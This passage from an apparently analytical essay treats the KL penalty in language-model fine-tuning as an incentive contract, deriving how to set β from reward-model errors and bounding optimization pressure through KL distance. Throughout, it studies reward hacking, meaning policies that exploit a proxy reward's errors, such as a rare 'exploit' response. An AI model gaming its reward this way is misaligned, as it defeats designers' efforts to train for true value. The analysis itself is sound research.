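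The reference policy can also need correcting. Wang and colleagues consider a model that gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the reward equals those values and 1/β is 1, the best policy gives the neutral answer only 23 percent of the time. Exaggerating the rewards to 0 and 3 raises this to 69 percent, and the user's average value from 1.23 to 1.69. With only two responses, this is the same as tripling the slope. The reward ranks the answers correctly here, so a steeper slope doesn't favor the wrong one. Wang and colleagues still cap the reward, because in practice a policy that moves too far from the reference policy may exploit errors in the reward model.

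### The slope as a regression coefficient

The contractor's case leads to all-or-nothing advice. A specific number is easier to derive when the measure is right in some situations and wrong in others. Gibbons cites Sears auto-repair shops, which paid mechanics based on the profits from repairs customers authorized. Mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs, California officials prepared to close the business statewide, and Sears abolished the plan in 1992.

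In the same year, the economist George Baker published a model that fits this case, in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*. The agent signs the contract, then sees what situation she is in, then chooses her effort. In each situation, a unit of effort adds f to the true value and g to the measure, and the principal can't observe either number. If effort e costs e²/2, she chooses e = bg, working hardest where the measure responds most. The average surplus is

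b × E[fg] − b² × E[g²]/2

and the slope that maximizes it is

b = E[fg]/E[g²]

The best slope is the coefficient from a regression of f on g without an intercept. It is the best estimate of how much true value comes with each extra unit of the measure, across the situations the agent will face.

Suppose that half of the cars need a repair and half don't, and that an hour of selling adds 1 to a mechanic's measured profits either way. If the repair is worth 1 on a faulty car and 0 on a sound one, the best slope is 0.5. If an unnecessary repair instead costs the firm 1 because customers find out about it, the best slope is zero, and the firm should pay a salary.

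Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that acting differently in different situations is mathematically the same as dividing effort among different tasks. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, uses a model with several tasks to describe any performance measure by two properties, its distortion and its risk. Gibbons sets out a simple version with two tasks and no risk aversion. Now f = (f₁, f₂) lists what each task adds to true value, g = (g₁, g₂) lists what each adds to the measure, and efforts a₁ and a₂ cost (a₁² + a₂²)/2. The agent chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂, and the best slope is

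b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²) = (|f|/|g|) × cos θ

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two lists, drawn as arrows, and θ is the angle between them.

For example, if the value weights are (3, 4) and the measure weights are (5, 0), the measure overstates the first task and omits the second. The best slope is then 15/25, or 0.6.

| Slope | Efforts | True value | Effort cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
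| 0.3 | (1.5, 0) | 4.5 | 1.125 | 3.375 |
| 0.6 | (3, 0) | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | (5, 0) | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | (6, 0) | 18 | 18 | 0 |

If the principal could dictate the efforts, she would choose (3, 4), which produce a value of 25 at a cost of 12.5, leaving a surplus of 12.5. The best linear contract yields a surplus of 4.5, or 36 percent of that maximum. A slope of 1, which would be optimal if the measure were perfect, yields 2.5.

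The best slope is 0.6 because the measure gives the first task a weight of 5 when it is worth 3. The bonus doesn't cause the agent to neglect the second task. Effort on that task is zero at every slope, since the two tasks don't compete for the agent's energy. If the principal rescaled the measure so that its weights were (3, 0), the best slope would be 1, and the efforts and the surplus would be the same. So a low slope, like a low 1/β, may reflect only the units of the measure.

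The angle θ doesn't depend on units. In *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006), the best surplus under risk neutrality is the first-best surplus times cos²θ. Here cos θ is 0.6, so the best surplus is 36 percent of the first-best surplus. Among measures of the same length as (5, 0), the perfectly aligned measure (3, 4) would have a best slope of 1, and the useless measure (4, −3) would have a best slope of zero.

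An employer rarely knows the weights in g, but a designer can learn more about them because a reward model is a network that she can differentiate. Wang and Huang propose calculating how strongly the score responds to each dimension of quality, asking experts or users how much each dimension matters, and comparing the two before deployment. They predict too much effort on dimensions that the score overweights, such as pleasing the user. The approach still needs a list of the dimensions that matter, and the most harmful errors may lie in a dimension that nobody listed.

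### From an angle to a correlation

The KL penalty allows a version of Baker's formula that needs no list of tasks. The following derivation combines his reasoning with the tilted policy. Suppose that each nat of KL distance costs the designer κ, in the same units as V. Whether a designer really bears such a cost is a separate question. κ differs from β, which is the price she writes into the training objective. She wants to choose β, or equivalently λ = 1/β, to maximize

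E[V] − κK

given that the policy will be the reference policy tilted by exp(λR).

The calculation that showed E[R] rising at the rate Var(R) works for true value too, with V(y) as the multiplier in place of R(y):

dE[V]/dλ = Cov(V, R)

where the covariance is under the current policy. The KL distance, as before, rises at the rate λ × Var(R). The designer should therefore stop where

λ = Cov(V, R)/(κ × Var(R))

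This condition is exact but awkward, because both the covariance and the variance depend on λ. For small λ, they are close to their values under the reference policy. The rise in true value is then about λ × Cov(V, R), and K is about λ² × Var(R)/2. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same two facts to study how tilting moves probability into a set of hard cases. With them, the formula above becomes a rule that the designer can apply before training, using only samples from the reference policy:

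β = κ × Var(R)/Cov(V, R)

The ratio Cov(V, R)/Var(R) is the slope from regressing true value on proxy reward. If the proxy equals the true value, the slope is 1 and β should equal κ, so that the training penalty per nat matches the true loss per nat. If an extra point of reward comes with only half a point of true value on average, β should be twice κ. The difference between β and κ corrects for the error in the proxy. When V and R are jointly normal, tilting doesn't change their covariance or variances, so the rule holds at every λ.

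Cos θ also has a counterpart here, the correlation between V and R under the reference policy. At the best small λ, the designer gains Cov(V, R)²/(2κVar(R)). With a perfect proxy, she would gain Var(V)/(2κ). The ratio of the first gain to the second is the squared correlation, which takes the place of cos²θ in Baker's model.

Budde's paper shows why this happens. The plain cosine assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the agent and don't interact. Budde generalizes it to any quadratic cost of effort by comparing the efforts the principal wants with the efforts the measure induces. In one of his examples, only one task has value but the measure counts two equally. The squared cosine is one half, but the corrected figure is three quarters because the two tasks are complements, which brings the agent's efforts closer to what the principal wants. For small departures from the reference policy,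 KL distance is a quadratic cost in which changing a response's probability by a given amount adds less to the KL distance the more common the response already is. With that cost, Budde's general measure becomes the squared correlation.

*When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?* (Schnedler, 2008) reaches the related conclusion that the best measure is tilted toward tasks the agent finds easy. For a policy, the easy tasks are the responses it already gives often. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also defines a good proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy, and in its theory, too, a higher correlation calls for less regularization.

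This use of correlation is compatible with a warning that Gibbons takes from Baker, because a policy acts by making some responses more common and others rarer, and a comparison across responses to the same prompt measures the effect of those actions. The warning is that a good measure is one that induces valuable actions, whatever its correlation with value. For example, a division's earnings and the firm's stock price may move together because the business cycle affects both, even though paying managers on earnings leads them to neglect the long run.

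The warning still applies across prompts. Answers to easy questions tend to be both better and higher-scoring than answers to hard ones, so pooling them could produce a high correlation even if the reward model could not distinguish good from bad answers to the same question. The policy can't exploit that pattern because it doesn't choose its prompts. A designer who uses one β for all prompts should calculate the covariance and variance within each prompt and average each over prompts before dividing.

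The formula also shows that the fixed-wage result carries over only if the covariance under the reference policy is zero, since only then is the best λ zero. K grows with the square of λ, so a small tilt adds almost nothing to it. If the covariance is positive, some reward is therefore better than none, however large κ is. A negative covariance would call for training against the proxy. The contractor abandoned care at the first dollar of bonus because he had been indifferent about how to spend his time. By contrast, a KL penalty applies to any change in the policy, so a small reward changes the policy only a little.

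### The rare response

In the earlier four-response example, the reward equals the true value for every response except an exploit, which has a reward of 4 and a true value of −2. The reference policy produces the exploit 1 percent of the time. Under that policy, Cov(V, R) is 0.305 and Var(R) is 0.502, so with κ = 1 the rule gives λ = 0.61, or β = 1.65.

The exact optimum is about 0.29, or β = 3.5. The next table shows the designer's gain over leaving the reference policy alone.

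| λ | Rise in E[V] | K (nats) | Actual net gain | Net gain predicted by the small-λ formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.067 |
| 0.50 | 0.096 | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.090 |
| 0.61 | 0.088 | 0.142 | −0.054 | 0.093 |
| 1.00 | −0.122 | 0.552 | −0.674 | 0.054 |

Following the rule would leave the designer worse off than not training at all, because of the exploit. Without the exploit, V and R would be equal, and the rule would correctly give λ = 1. With it, the ordinary responses contribute 0.39 to the starting covariance and the exploit subtracts 0.09. By λ = 0.29, the exploit has grown from 1 percent of responses to 2.5 percent and subtracts 0.21, while the ordinary responses still contribute about 0.40. The covariance has fallen to 0.19, and the variance of the reward has risen to 0.66.

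The squared correlation also overstates how much the designer can gain from this proxy. It is 0.40 under the reference policy, but her best gain with the proxy is 22 percent of what she would gain with a perfect one. The approximation works well for the perfect proxy, predicting a gain of 0.232 when the exact figure is 0.226. It fails for the flawed proxy because the flaw affects a rare response with an extreme reward, and tilting makes the probability of such responses grow fastest.

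A designer could improve the estimate by also measuring, on samples from the reference policy, how fast the covariance and the variance will initially change. In this example, that lowers λ from 0.61 to 0.36, most of the way to the optimum. But these estimates all depend on the exploit appearing in the sample. If she scores 100 responses by hand, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them is the exploit. The proxy would then look perfect, so she would choose λ = 1 and lose 0.67.

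The exploit's true value matters too. If it were about −11.3 instead of −2, the covariance under the reference policy would be zero, and even the weakest reward would do no good. So a response that makes up 1 percent of the policy's output would be enough to justify a fixed wage. This is the closest the four-response example comes to the building contractor example, where neglecting one task made the whole job worthless.

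Lowering λ is a crude remedy for such a flaw. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* observes that it slows the movement of probability toward the hard cases but can't guarantee a change of direction without information about which cases are hard. Instead of using the regression rule, one can search for the best setting directly, as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) does for methods such as best-of-n. The paper derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect proxy too strongly must eventually reduce performance, and it presents HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding the best strength of selection. In its experiments, limiting selection this way clearly outperformed standard best-of-n.

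### Noise

Random error in the measure lowers the best setting in both models, but for different reasons. With risk aversion, Budde's version of Baker's formula is

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂² + rσ²)

In the example with weights (3, 4) and (5, 0), setting rσ² to 25 halves the slope to 0.3 and the surplus to 2.25. Noise reduces them only when the agent is risk-averse (r > 0). A risk-neutral agent would choose the same effort and cost the same to employ however noisy the measure was, because she chooses her effort before the error occurs and can do nothing about it.

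Some noise in training is harmless in this way. If a rater gives the same response a 3 one day and a 5 the next, the best policy depends only on the average, although the training run may need more samples to find it. But a reward model's errors persist. If it overrates a response, it does so every time, and the policy can learn to give that response more often. The policy is like the agent in Baker's 1992 model, who sees her situation before she acts, or like a mechanic who knows which cars are sound.

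Suppose the reward is R = V + Z, where the error Z differs from response to response but is independent of the true value under the reference policy. Then Cov(V, R) is just Var(V), and the rule for λ becomes

λ = (1/κ) × Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(Z))

If the errors vary as much as the true values, the designer should halve λ. The fraction on the right also appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which shows that when a true reward and an independent error are both normally distributed, selecting for their sum, the proxy reward, raises each in proportion to its variance. With equal variances, half of any increase in the proxy reward comes from the true reward. The result holds approximately if the error is small and bounded instead of normal.

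The fraction has the same form as the one-task slope 1/(1 + rσ²), with Var(Z)/Var(V) in place of rσ², but it doesn't involve risk aversion. Errors of this kind lower the best λ even when the policy is optimized only for averages, because part of each nat of KL divergence goes into selecting responses that the reward model happens to overrate.

At a given λ, independent noise in the proxy increases the KL distance but leaves the average true value the same as with a perfect proxy. Since exp(λ(V + Z)) is exp(λV) times exp(λZ), tilting changes the distribution of the true value V exactly as it would without noise, and separately changes the distribution of the error Z. For example, if V and Z are both normal with variance 1 and λ is 1, the average true value rises by 1 at a KL distance of 1 nat, whereas a perfect proxy would achieve the same rise at half a nat.

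Independent noise can therefore never make true value fall as λ rises. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their formula. True value did eventually fall in their experiments, so they infer that the errors either broke the formula's assumptions or were not simply noise. The exploit in the four-response example shows one way this can happen. Its error is large and falls on the worst response, so selecting for the error also selects for low value. If independent noise were the proxy's only flaw and KL divergence did not itself reduce the designer's payoff, she would have no reason to limit λ.

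## Where the contract reading breaks down

In the contract model, an employer has a reason to limit incentives even when her measure is perfect and her agent doesn't mind risk, because effort is a burden to the agent and she ends up paying for it. It is much less clear that a KL penalty represents a burden to anyone.

### Who bears the cost

The clerk from the earlier example has a bonus of $200 per point and a cost of $100 per nat. The bonus raises the share of the time she flatters from 50 percent to 88.1 percent. That moves her 0.328 nats from her habits, which costs her about $33. Because she could turn the job down, her pay has to cover that cost, and Holmstrom and Milgrom include the compensation in the fixed part of her pay.

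A language model can't turn the job down, and nobody receives the β × K that the training objective subtracts.

Suppose κ, the designer's own loss per nat, is zero. With a perfect proxy, she should raise λ without limit, so that the policy approaches giving only its best response. An employer with a perfect measure and a risk-neutral agent, by contrast, would stop at a slope of 1. If the proxy has the flaw in the four-response example, the exploit is the designer's only reason to stop. She should do so at a λ of about 0.5, where average true value peaks, compared with 0.29 when κ was 1.

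The analogy works better if KL distance tracks something the designer values, such as fluency, existing skills or variety. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) takes this view, calling the KL term an "adjustment cost (or information cost)". It contrasts training a reward into a model with choosing among the responses of an unchanged model, which stays broadly capable.

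The best evidence that moving away from the original model does real harm comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with either reinforcement learning or example answers and no KL penalty. They then tested the model's older skills on unrelated benchmarks and found that forgetting rose with the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task. A quadratic curve in KL divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. In a toy experiment with small image classifiers, it explained 96 percent, whichever training method they used. The size of the change in the network's weights predicted forgetting less consistently.

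This doesn't quite supply a value for κ, because a quadratic curve has no constant rate per nat. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured the divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, averaging over the original model's responses instead of the new one's. The two directions can give very different values. If the original model flatters half the time, a model that always flatters is 0.693 nats away by the penalty's measure and infinitely far away by theirs, because it never gives a response that the original model often gave.

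The penalty may also do little to prevent forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with β at 0.05 and at zero, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The trade-off between gaining new skills and losing old ones was similar in both cases, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting mainly to the model learning from its own current responses. Shenfeld and colleagues agree that this keeps the model close to where it started. Moving far from the starting model may therefore cause forgetting even though a penalty on distance prevents little of it, because the model would not have moved far anyway. However, both groups rewarded correct answers, and a model might move further if trained on a learned reward that it could exploit.

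The cost in the contract could also be lost diversity. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps declining without a KL penalty. The penalty preserves some diversity if the starting model is reasonably capable, but it lowers training accuracy.

The size of that sacrifice varies widely between tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares the penalty with replay, which trains the model again on correct solutions it found earlier. On the PantryPlan task, with β at 0.3, the diversity score was 0.931 with the penalty and 0.557 with replay, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts with the penalty. On MathIR, with the same β, the diversity score was only 0.099 with the penalty and 0.039 with replay, while the success rate was 21 percent with the penalty and 82 percent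 with replay. The starting model already had a diversity score of 0.91 on PantryPlan, so staying close to it preserved useful diversity.

Some designers also want a penalty to help with training itself. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) studies training in which a verifier scores every answer correctly, so the proxy has no faults to exploit. It still finds that a KL penalty can stabilize learning when the model trains on responses that differ a lot from those it would currently give. The contract model does not include this reason for a positive β, which applies even if the final policy's distance from the reference policy does the designer no harm.

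κ can be positive, but that depends on the task and on how good the reference policy is. A designer who treats β as a measure of κ is assuming something about κ that she needs to find out.

### No free shirking

Georgiadis and colleagues assume monotonicity, meaning that higher output always costs the agent more. The idea behind this assumption is that textbook agents would rather do less. One justification is free disposal, since an agent who can throw output away unnoticed can turn a good output distribution into a worse one at no cost.

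A KL cost applies to any change in the clerk's habits, whether her answers get better or worse. Suppose she gives good answers half the time and changing her habits costs her $100 per nat. If her employer fined her $200 for each good answer, she would cut them to 11.9 percent. That change would cost her $33, the same as the improvement she would make for a $200 bonus. Under monotonicity, she would stop giving good answers altogether, since getting worse would be free.

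Krähmer excludes divergence costs from his model for this reason. He adds that they are infinite for any distribution that leaves out a possible outcome, but the KL penalty in training stays finite when a policy drops a response, as the always-flattering policy shows.

If "output" means the proxy reward, the tilted policy is still optimal under free disposal. Even if the clerk could secretly lower her own scores at no cost, she never would, because each point earns her b dollars.

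The difference matters for qualities that the reward misses. A building contractor paid a bonus for speed can stop taking care without losing anything. A KL penalty, however, applies to a policy that becomes less careful just as it does to one that becomes more careful. This makes the policy more like the agents in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, who do some work without an incentive, than like the textbook agent who shirks. Georgiadis and colleagues concede that monotonicity can fail in practice, since an agent may be unable to produce some distributions that are worse than ones she can produce. A language model that almost never misspells a word is a reasonable example, since it would take a strong reward to make it misspell most words.

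An employer would like a contract to penalize neglect heavily and improvement lightly. The KL penalty instead depends on how rare each behavior was under the reference policy, so it protects a good reference policy but also makes a bad one harder to correct.

### One coefficient, many slopes

Holmstrom and Milgrom's contract has a separate slope for each measure, so a school district could pay $200 per point in reading and $50 per point in arithmetic. But in training, β is a single number that applies to everything the model does.

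Even with a single β, the designer can set a separate slope for each measure by weighting the measures in the reward. If R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, the tilted policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(w₁R₁/β + w₂R₂/β), so the slopes are w₁/β and w₂/β. She could also vary β from prompt to prompt, since each prompt has its own tilted policy, using a low β for questions whose answers she can check and a high one for requests for advice. But she can't separately choose how heavily one departure is penalized relative to another on the same prompt, because the reference policy determines that.

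Another passage in Holmstrom and Milgrom gives a stronger reason to doubt that 1/β should be called a slope. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by restricting the activities that compete with it. "Constraints are substitutes for performance incentives," they write, and firms use them extensively where performance is hard to assess. They predict that a salesperson on commission will have more freedom to do personal business during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to do the firm's work.

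The KL penalty can also be written as a constraint, with the designer maximizing E[R] while keeping K within a fixed limit. If the limit binds, the solution is again a tilted policy, and β is the multiplier on the constraint, meaning the extra expected reward from allowing one more nat. For any given reward, the penalty and the constraint can produce identical policies.

A fixed β and a fixed KL budget give different results when the reward changes. In the flattery example, β is 0.5 and the policy flatters 88.1 percent of the time. If every reward is multiplied by ten and β stays fixed, the policy flatters practically always. With a budget of 0.328 nats, it still flatters 88.1 percent of the time, and the multiplier on the KL constraint rises from 0.5 to 5. Ziegler and colleagues were in effect using a budget when they adjusted β to reach a target KL distance.

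Reading the penalty as a constraint removes the puzzle about who bears it, because β then measures how much expected reward would rise per unit of extra KL if the limit were relaxed slightly, and it need not be a burden on anyone. This reading describes β better when the designer has a distance in mind but no estimate of κ. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's constraints are more selective than a KL limit. A firm that forbids its sales staff to sell competitors' products is ruling out a specific activity. A KL limit applies to every departure from the reference policy, good or bad, so it is closer to telling an employee to do the job roughly as before.

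Firms also choose the strength of incentives and the tightness of rules separately. Holmstrom and Milgrom advise combining steep incentives with freedom, or weak incentives with tight rules. In training, β sets both, so lowering it strengthens the incentive and loosens the limit on the policy. Under both readings, β should be higher when the reward is poor, so that recommendation doesn't distinguish them.

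### Shapes other than a straight line

If an agent can choose any distribution at a KL cost, the best contract may not be linear in output. Hebert finds that debt is best in his benchmark model. Under a debt contract, an investor receives everything the project earns up to a fixed amount, and the entrepreneur who runs it keeps the rest.

With a KL cost, the loss is approximately the variance of the investor's payment divided by 2c, and debt has the least variance among payments that satisfy limited liability and have the same average. Suppose a project returns 0, 2 or 4 with equal probability and the investor needs to receive 1 on average. A fixed payment of 1 would leave incentives undisturbed, but the entrepreneur cannot make it when the project returns nothing. Half the shares would give the investor 0, 1 or 2, with a variance of 0.67. A debt of 1.5 would give him 0, 1.5 or 1.5, with a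 variance of 0.50. If c is 10, the loss is 0.033 with shares and 0.025 with debt. In some of Hebert's other models, a mixture of debt and equity is exactly optimal and pure debt is nearly optimal.

Mattsson and Weibull also obtain debt when the agent is risk-neutral. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025) describes their effort cost as based on the KL divergence between an initial distribution and the one the agent chooses. When the agent is risk-averse, their best contract combines debt with a rule for sharing whatever exceeds a threshold. For one degree of risk aversion, the shares are fixed, so the contract is linear above the threshold.

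These results depend on the form of the cost. With a KL cost, the agent gives every outcome some probability, so every payment in the contract affects her. In Krähmer's model, where costs are monotone, the best distribution gives probability to only a few outcomes. Many contracts then do equally well, because the payments for outcomes that never occur can vary within wide limits.

The argument for debt doesn't carry over to training, because the designer doesn't pay the reward out of the true value. If she could score V directly and had a real loss of κ per nat, she could set R = V and β = κ. The training objective would then match her own, and a linear reward would be optimal. Debt is the constrained version of this arrangement, for an agent who has to hand over money and can't hand over more than she has.

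Wang and colleagues restore a limit of this kind. In their appendix, the provider of the reward model is the principal, the language model is the agent, the reward model is the contract, and the response is the outcome. Rewards must lie between 0 and a maximum B, a bound they compare to limits on payments. The principal maximizes the user's average utility without subtracting the reward or the KL penalty, so κ is zero and only the bound on rewards constrains her. They prove that the resulting KL distance is at most on the order of B/β.

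Under these assumptions, the best reward function gives B to every response whose utility is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. Under the tilted policy, raising the reward for one response makes it more common and all the others less common, which helps the user only if that response's utility is above the current average. The threshold therefore has to equal the average utility of the policy that results, and Wang and colleagues find it numerically from a sample of the reference policy's responses.

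Their example of a politically slanted model has only two responses, so it can't show the advantage of a threshold over a steeper line, but the four-response example can. In the next table, the designer mistakes the proxy R for the user's utility and applies the threshold rule to R.

| Reward | Poor | Adequate | Good | Exploit | E[V] | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.66 | 0 |
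| Linear, λ = 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.534 | 0.159 | 0.048 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Threshold, B/β = 2 | 0.244 | 0.305 | 0.406 | 0.045 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Threshold, B/β = 4 | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.773 | 0.086 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| Threshold, B/β = 5 | 0.162 | 0.202 | 0.036 | 0.600 | −0.92 | 2.09 |

No linear reward does better than 0.76 here at any λ. The threshold reward reaches 1.45 with the same flawed proxy because it gives the exploit no more than it gives a good answer. Somewhere between 4 and 5, though, the average proxy reward passes 2. Good answers, which score exactly 2, then count as below average and earn nothing, so the exploit takes over and the threshold reward fails suddenly instead of gradually, as a linear reward does.

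In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, because small errors near a sharp threshold can flip the reward. They tested the curve on two 8-billion-parameter models, using methods that steer a fixed model's choice of words instead of retraining it. The average reward rose in every comparison they report. With one model and dataset, it was 2.95 without steering, 3.26 with the ordinary reward and 3.40 with the reshaped one. Capping the ordinary reward gave 3.29.

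Those averages come from the same kind of reward model that did the steering, so they can't rule out exploitation of its errors. GPT-4, acting as a judge, rated the reshaped method's responses at least as good as the ordinary method's 67 percent of the time on average. That figure includes ties, so it is weaker evidence than a 67 percent win rate. The experiments suggest that a reward's shape is worth tuning as well as its strength, but they don't test retraining, which gives a policy more opportunity to find exploits.

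The algebra of the KL penalty allows a nonlinear contract, since R can be any function of the response. But nonlinearity is a problem for the narrower idea that a designer's main decision is how steep to make the contract. Wang and colleagues' threshold differs by prompt, which they note amounts to a different reward strength for each prompt.

### Rival accounts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) treats the reward as a contract but gives no special role to its slope. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every situation. According to Wang and colleagues, the paper explains reward hacking as a consequence of such gaps, and its framework is mostly conceptual.

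On this view, the reference policy's good behavior fills gaps in the reward, and the KL penalty keeps training from overriding it. This agrees with the argument for a low incentive slope when the performance measure misses much of what matters, but it doesn't provide a formula for β.

Wang and Huang model incompleteness mathematically. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort and behaves as though a share h of its motivation came from the evaluation and the rest from the principal's true objective. It therefore gives a measured dimension a weight of hr + (1 − h)w, where r is the dimension's weight in the evaluation and w its true weight, and gives an unmeasured dimension only (1 − h)w.

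Suppose there are two dimensions, each with a true weight of 1, and the evaluation gives the first a weight of 1 and omits the second. The agent has one unit of effort to divide between them, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split gives the highest true value, 1.41. If h is 0.5, the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into the measured dimension, and the true value is 1.34. If h is 0.9, it puts in 99 percent, and the true value is 1.09.

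Doubling both of the agent's weights would not change how it divides its budget, so the model has no overall incentive strength for a designer to reduce. The closest parameter is h, which Wang and Huang treat as a property to estimate by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation. At h = 0 the agent does exactly what the principal wants, whereas an infinite β only returns the reference policy, with whatever faults it has.

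The fixed budget in Wang and Huang's model also creates a conflict between tasks, because extra effort on a measured dimension must be taken from other dimensions. A KL penalty doesn't build in this conflict. Under the penalty, the effect of rewarding one quality on another depends on how often the two occur together in the reference policy's responses. If 70 percent of its answers are accurate, whether polite or curt, rewarding politeness leaves accuracy at 70 percent for every value of β. If half its answers are polite and those are accurate 60 percent of the time, against 80 percent for the curt ones, the same reward pushes accuracy toward 60 percent. Wang and Huang say that their result holds for any alignment method. It is plausible that unmeasured qualities fall short of the ideal under any method, but it doesn't follow that training makes them worse than they were.

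Wang and Huang's other main result concerns AI agents that use tools. Each tool and each interacting pair of tools adds a dimension of quality. If a fifth of all pairs interact, 10 tools create 19 dimensions and 100 tools create 1,090. An evaluation that covered 1.5 dimensions per tool would cover 79 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 14 percent with 100. Under the contract reading, such a decline in coverage would usually be a reason to lower the slope. Their model has no slope to lower, so it suggests improving the evaluation instead.

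Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading has no employer, worker or cost. In it, exp(R/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response. Chen and colleagues draw on the same work to study forgetting. In a simulation, they represented old knowledge and a new task as two separate peaks. Training on examples of the new task reduced the overlap with the old peak by 12 percentage points, while simulated reinforcement learning moved the new peak into place and left the old one largely intact.

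If R were a log-likelihood, Bayes' rule would require β to be 1. But designers train reward models to predict people's comparisons, not to estimate that log-likelihood, so neither the Bayesian reading nor the incomplete-contract reading determines β.

The Bayesian and contract readings imply different choices of β when the reward is perfect and KL distance does no harm. A principal would then lower β toward zero, while Korbak and colleagues would keep it positive to preserve variety. The contract reading suits a designer who needs the right answer to an arithmetic problem, but it is much less useful to one who wants varied continuations of a story, unless she includes that variety in V.

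## Theorems on KL distance as a measure of optimization pressure

Theorems only partly support the idea that the KL distance K measures optimization pressure. If extreme proxy rewards are rare enough, K limits how far any policy can raise the average proxy reward. It doesn't determine how close a policy comes to that limit, or whether true value rises or falls as the average proxy reward increases.

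### Selection in nats

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring how strongly a process optimizes by the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The score is the base-2 logarithm of one over that share, so an outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits.

KL distance gives the same number for a policy that keeps only the best responses. Suppose a policy draws from the reference policy until it gets a response in the top fraction q by proxy reward. Every response in that fraction becomes 1/q times as common and the rest disappear, so

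K = ln(1/q)

Keeping only the top 1 percent of outputs gives a K of 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits. This is the smallest K possible for a policy whose outputs are always in the top 1 percent.

A policy can have the same K without selecting for reward. Suppose the reference policy answers in French 1 percent of the time, and its French answers score the same as its English ones. A policy that always answered in French would also be 4.6 nats from the reference. This change would not affect Yudkowsky's measure, which includes only improvements in the ranking. K is an upper limit on selection because it includes every change to the policy.

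One reader of the essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. A later comment distinguished power, which is visible in the results, from effort or "pressure", which depends on how the search works. The objection also applies to K, because a program that draws about 100 responses to find one in the top 1 percent has the same K as a network trained to produce such responses on the first attempt.

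### Best-of-n

The KL distance of best-of-n is easy to calculate when no two responses tie and each one is very unlikely. Let u be a response's percentile by proxy reward, from 0 to 1. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. K is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the winners. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

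K = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.4 nats for 10 draws, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, though many researchers had used it as if it were always exact. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely responses, like the model that flatters half the time. Best-of-10 makes that model flatter almost always, which puts it 0.685 nats from the reference policy, about half the formula's value. With 1,000 draws, the formula gives 5.9 nats, but the true distance can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

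They also show that if every response has a different score and none has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the distance by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 100 draws and responses no likelier than one in ten million, that is 0.002 nats. Long answers are usually improbable enough to keep this error small, but the bound doesn't apply to a coarse reward, which gives many responses the same score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extends the upper bound to rewards with ties. If a checker marks answers only right or wrong and the model is right half the time, the distance again stays below 0.693 nats, however long and varied the answers are. A researcher who uses the formula to plot such results will therefore overstate how far the policy has moved.

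### The square root of KL distance

The KL distance of a tilted policy rises with λ at the rate λVar(R), as shown earlier. While the variance stays near its starting value σ²,

K ≈ λ²σ²/2, so λ ≈ √(2K)/σ

The slope is therefore proportional to the square root of K. A policy at 4 nats has had twice the slope of a policy at 1 nat. For the textbook agent, K corresponds to the cost of effort and √K to the effort.

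A related limit holds for every policy, however a designer arrives at it. It requires the reward to be sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, which roughly means that extreme scores are no more common than on a bell curve. Formally, the average of exp(t(R − μ)) must be at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t, where μ is the average reward. No policy beats the tilted policy on its own objective, so for any policy and any t > 0,

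t × E[R] − K ≤ ln Z ≤ tμ + t²σ²/2

where Z is computed with λ = t. Rearranging gives

E[R] − μ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which leaves

E[R] − μ ≤ σ√(2K)

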